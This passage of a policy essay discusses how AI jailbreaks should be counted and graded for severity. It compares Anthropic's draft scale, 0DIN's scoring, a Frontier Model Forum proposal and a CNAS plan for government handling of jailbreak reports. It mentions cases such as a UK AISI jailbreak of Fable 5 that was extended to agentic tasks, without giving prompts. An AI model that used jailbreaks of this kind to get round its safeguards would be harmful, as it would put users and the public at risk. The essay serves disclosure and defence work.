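Suppose one jailbreak makes a model help with six kinds of cyberattack. A registry with a separate entry for each combination of jailbreak and task would list it six times. On Anthropic's scale, it is one jailbreak with a higher breadth score. Counting it once seems closer to how most people would describe it, and the total number of entries doesn't depend on how many tasks somebody tried.

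Breadth on this scale doesn't include the number of AI products affected. One jailbreak in CERT/CC's notes worked on eight services and could have received eight CVE IDs, but the number of services would not raise its breadth score. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the scoring system used by 0DIN, the bug-bounty program that supplies many of AVID's jailbreak reports. The system includes a separate "blast radius" for a jailbreak's impact across models.

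In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own system, modelled on the CVSS scores for software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria broadly match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Both grade a jailbreak's scope rather than giving a broader jailbreak more entries.

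### A grade still needs a unit

People have to decide what one jailbreak is before they can grade its breadth. Suppose a researcher reports three prompts built on a similar idea, each of which makes a model exploit a different vulnerability. These invented scores show the effect of grouping them:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three jailbreaks, each | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
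| One jailbreak | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

A researcher who wants a quick response has a reason to present the prompts as one broad jailbreak, unless each report earns a reward, which is a reason to submit three. The developer may prefer three narrow jailbreaks with low severity grades to a single serious one. Such disagreements are likely, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies already contest the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI sends them.

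Anthropic's draft offers a partial remedy by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's level if it combines with other known jailbreaks to create a much greater risk. Reviewers could use this to correct the levels if someone had split the prompts too finely. If someone had defined a jailbreak too broadly, reviewers would have to split it and score the parts again, because they could not correct the mistake by lowering its level.

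Grading jailbreaks by severity also doesn't make the total count meaningful. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks, so a list of 100 CJS-1 jailbreaks would be less serious than a list with one CJS-4. A separate count for each level would be more useful, provided that everyone groups prompts in the same way.

### A central office for jailbreak reports

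CNAS proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack "and its variants", test it on other companies' models, assess its severity, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. The government could then choose a response to match the risk, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access.

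CNAS would assess severity on four axes of its own:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content or behavior is.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

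The agencies would reproduce an attack together with its variants, so the natural unit is a case made up of related prompts. Each case would need a separate result for each variant on each model. Testing 20 variants on ten models would produce one case and 200 results. The agencies could then report that a company had blocked 15 of the variants, which a single entry for the technique could not show.

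CNAS does not propose a rule for deciding when a variant is different enough to be a new case, but an example from its own account shows why the agencies would need one. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. On the depth axis, this looks like one jailbreak that became more serious. But if Anthropic had already blocked the first version, the extended one might need a new fix and a new warning to the government, which would be a good reason to open a second case.

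The agencies could group prompts by their main technique, but when a prompt combines several, they would have to decide which is the main one. They could instead group prompts that the same repair blocks. That is closer to CVE's test and more useful to developers, but the count could differ between companies, because one company's new filter might block two prompts that another company had to deal with separately.
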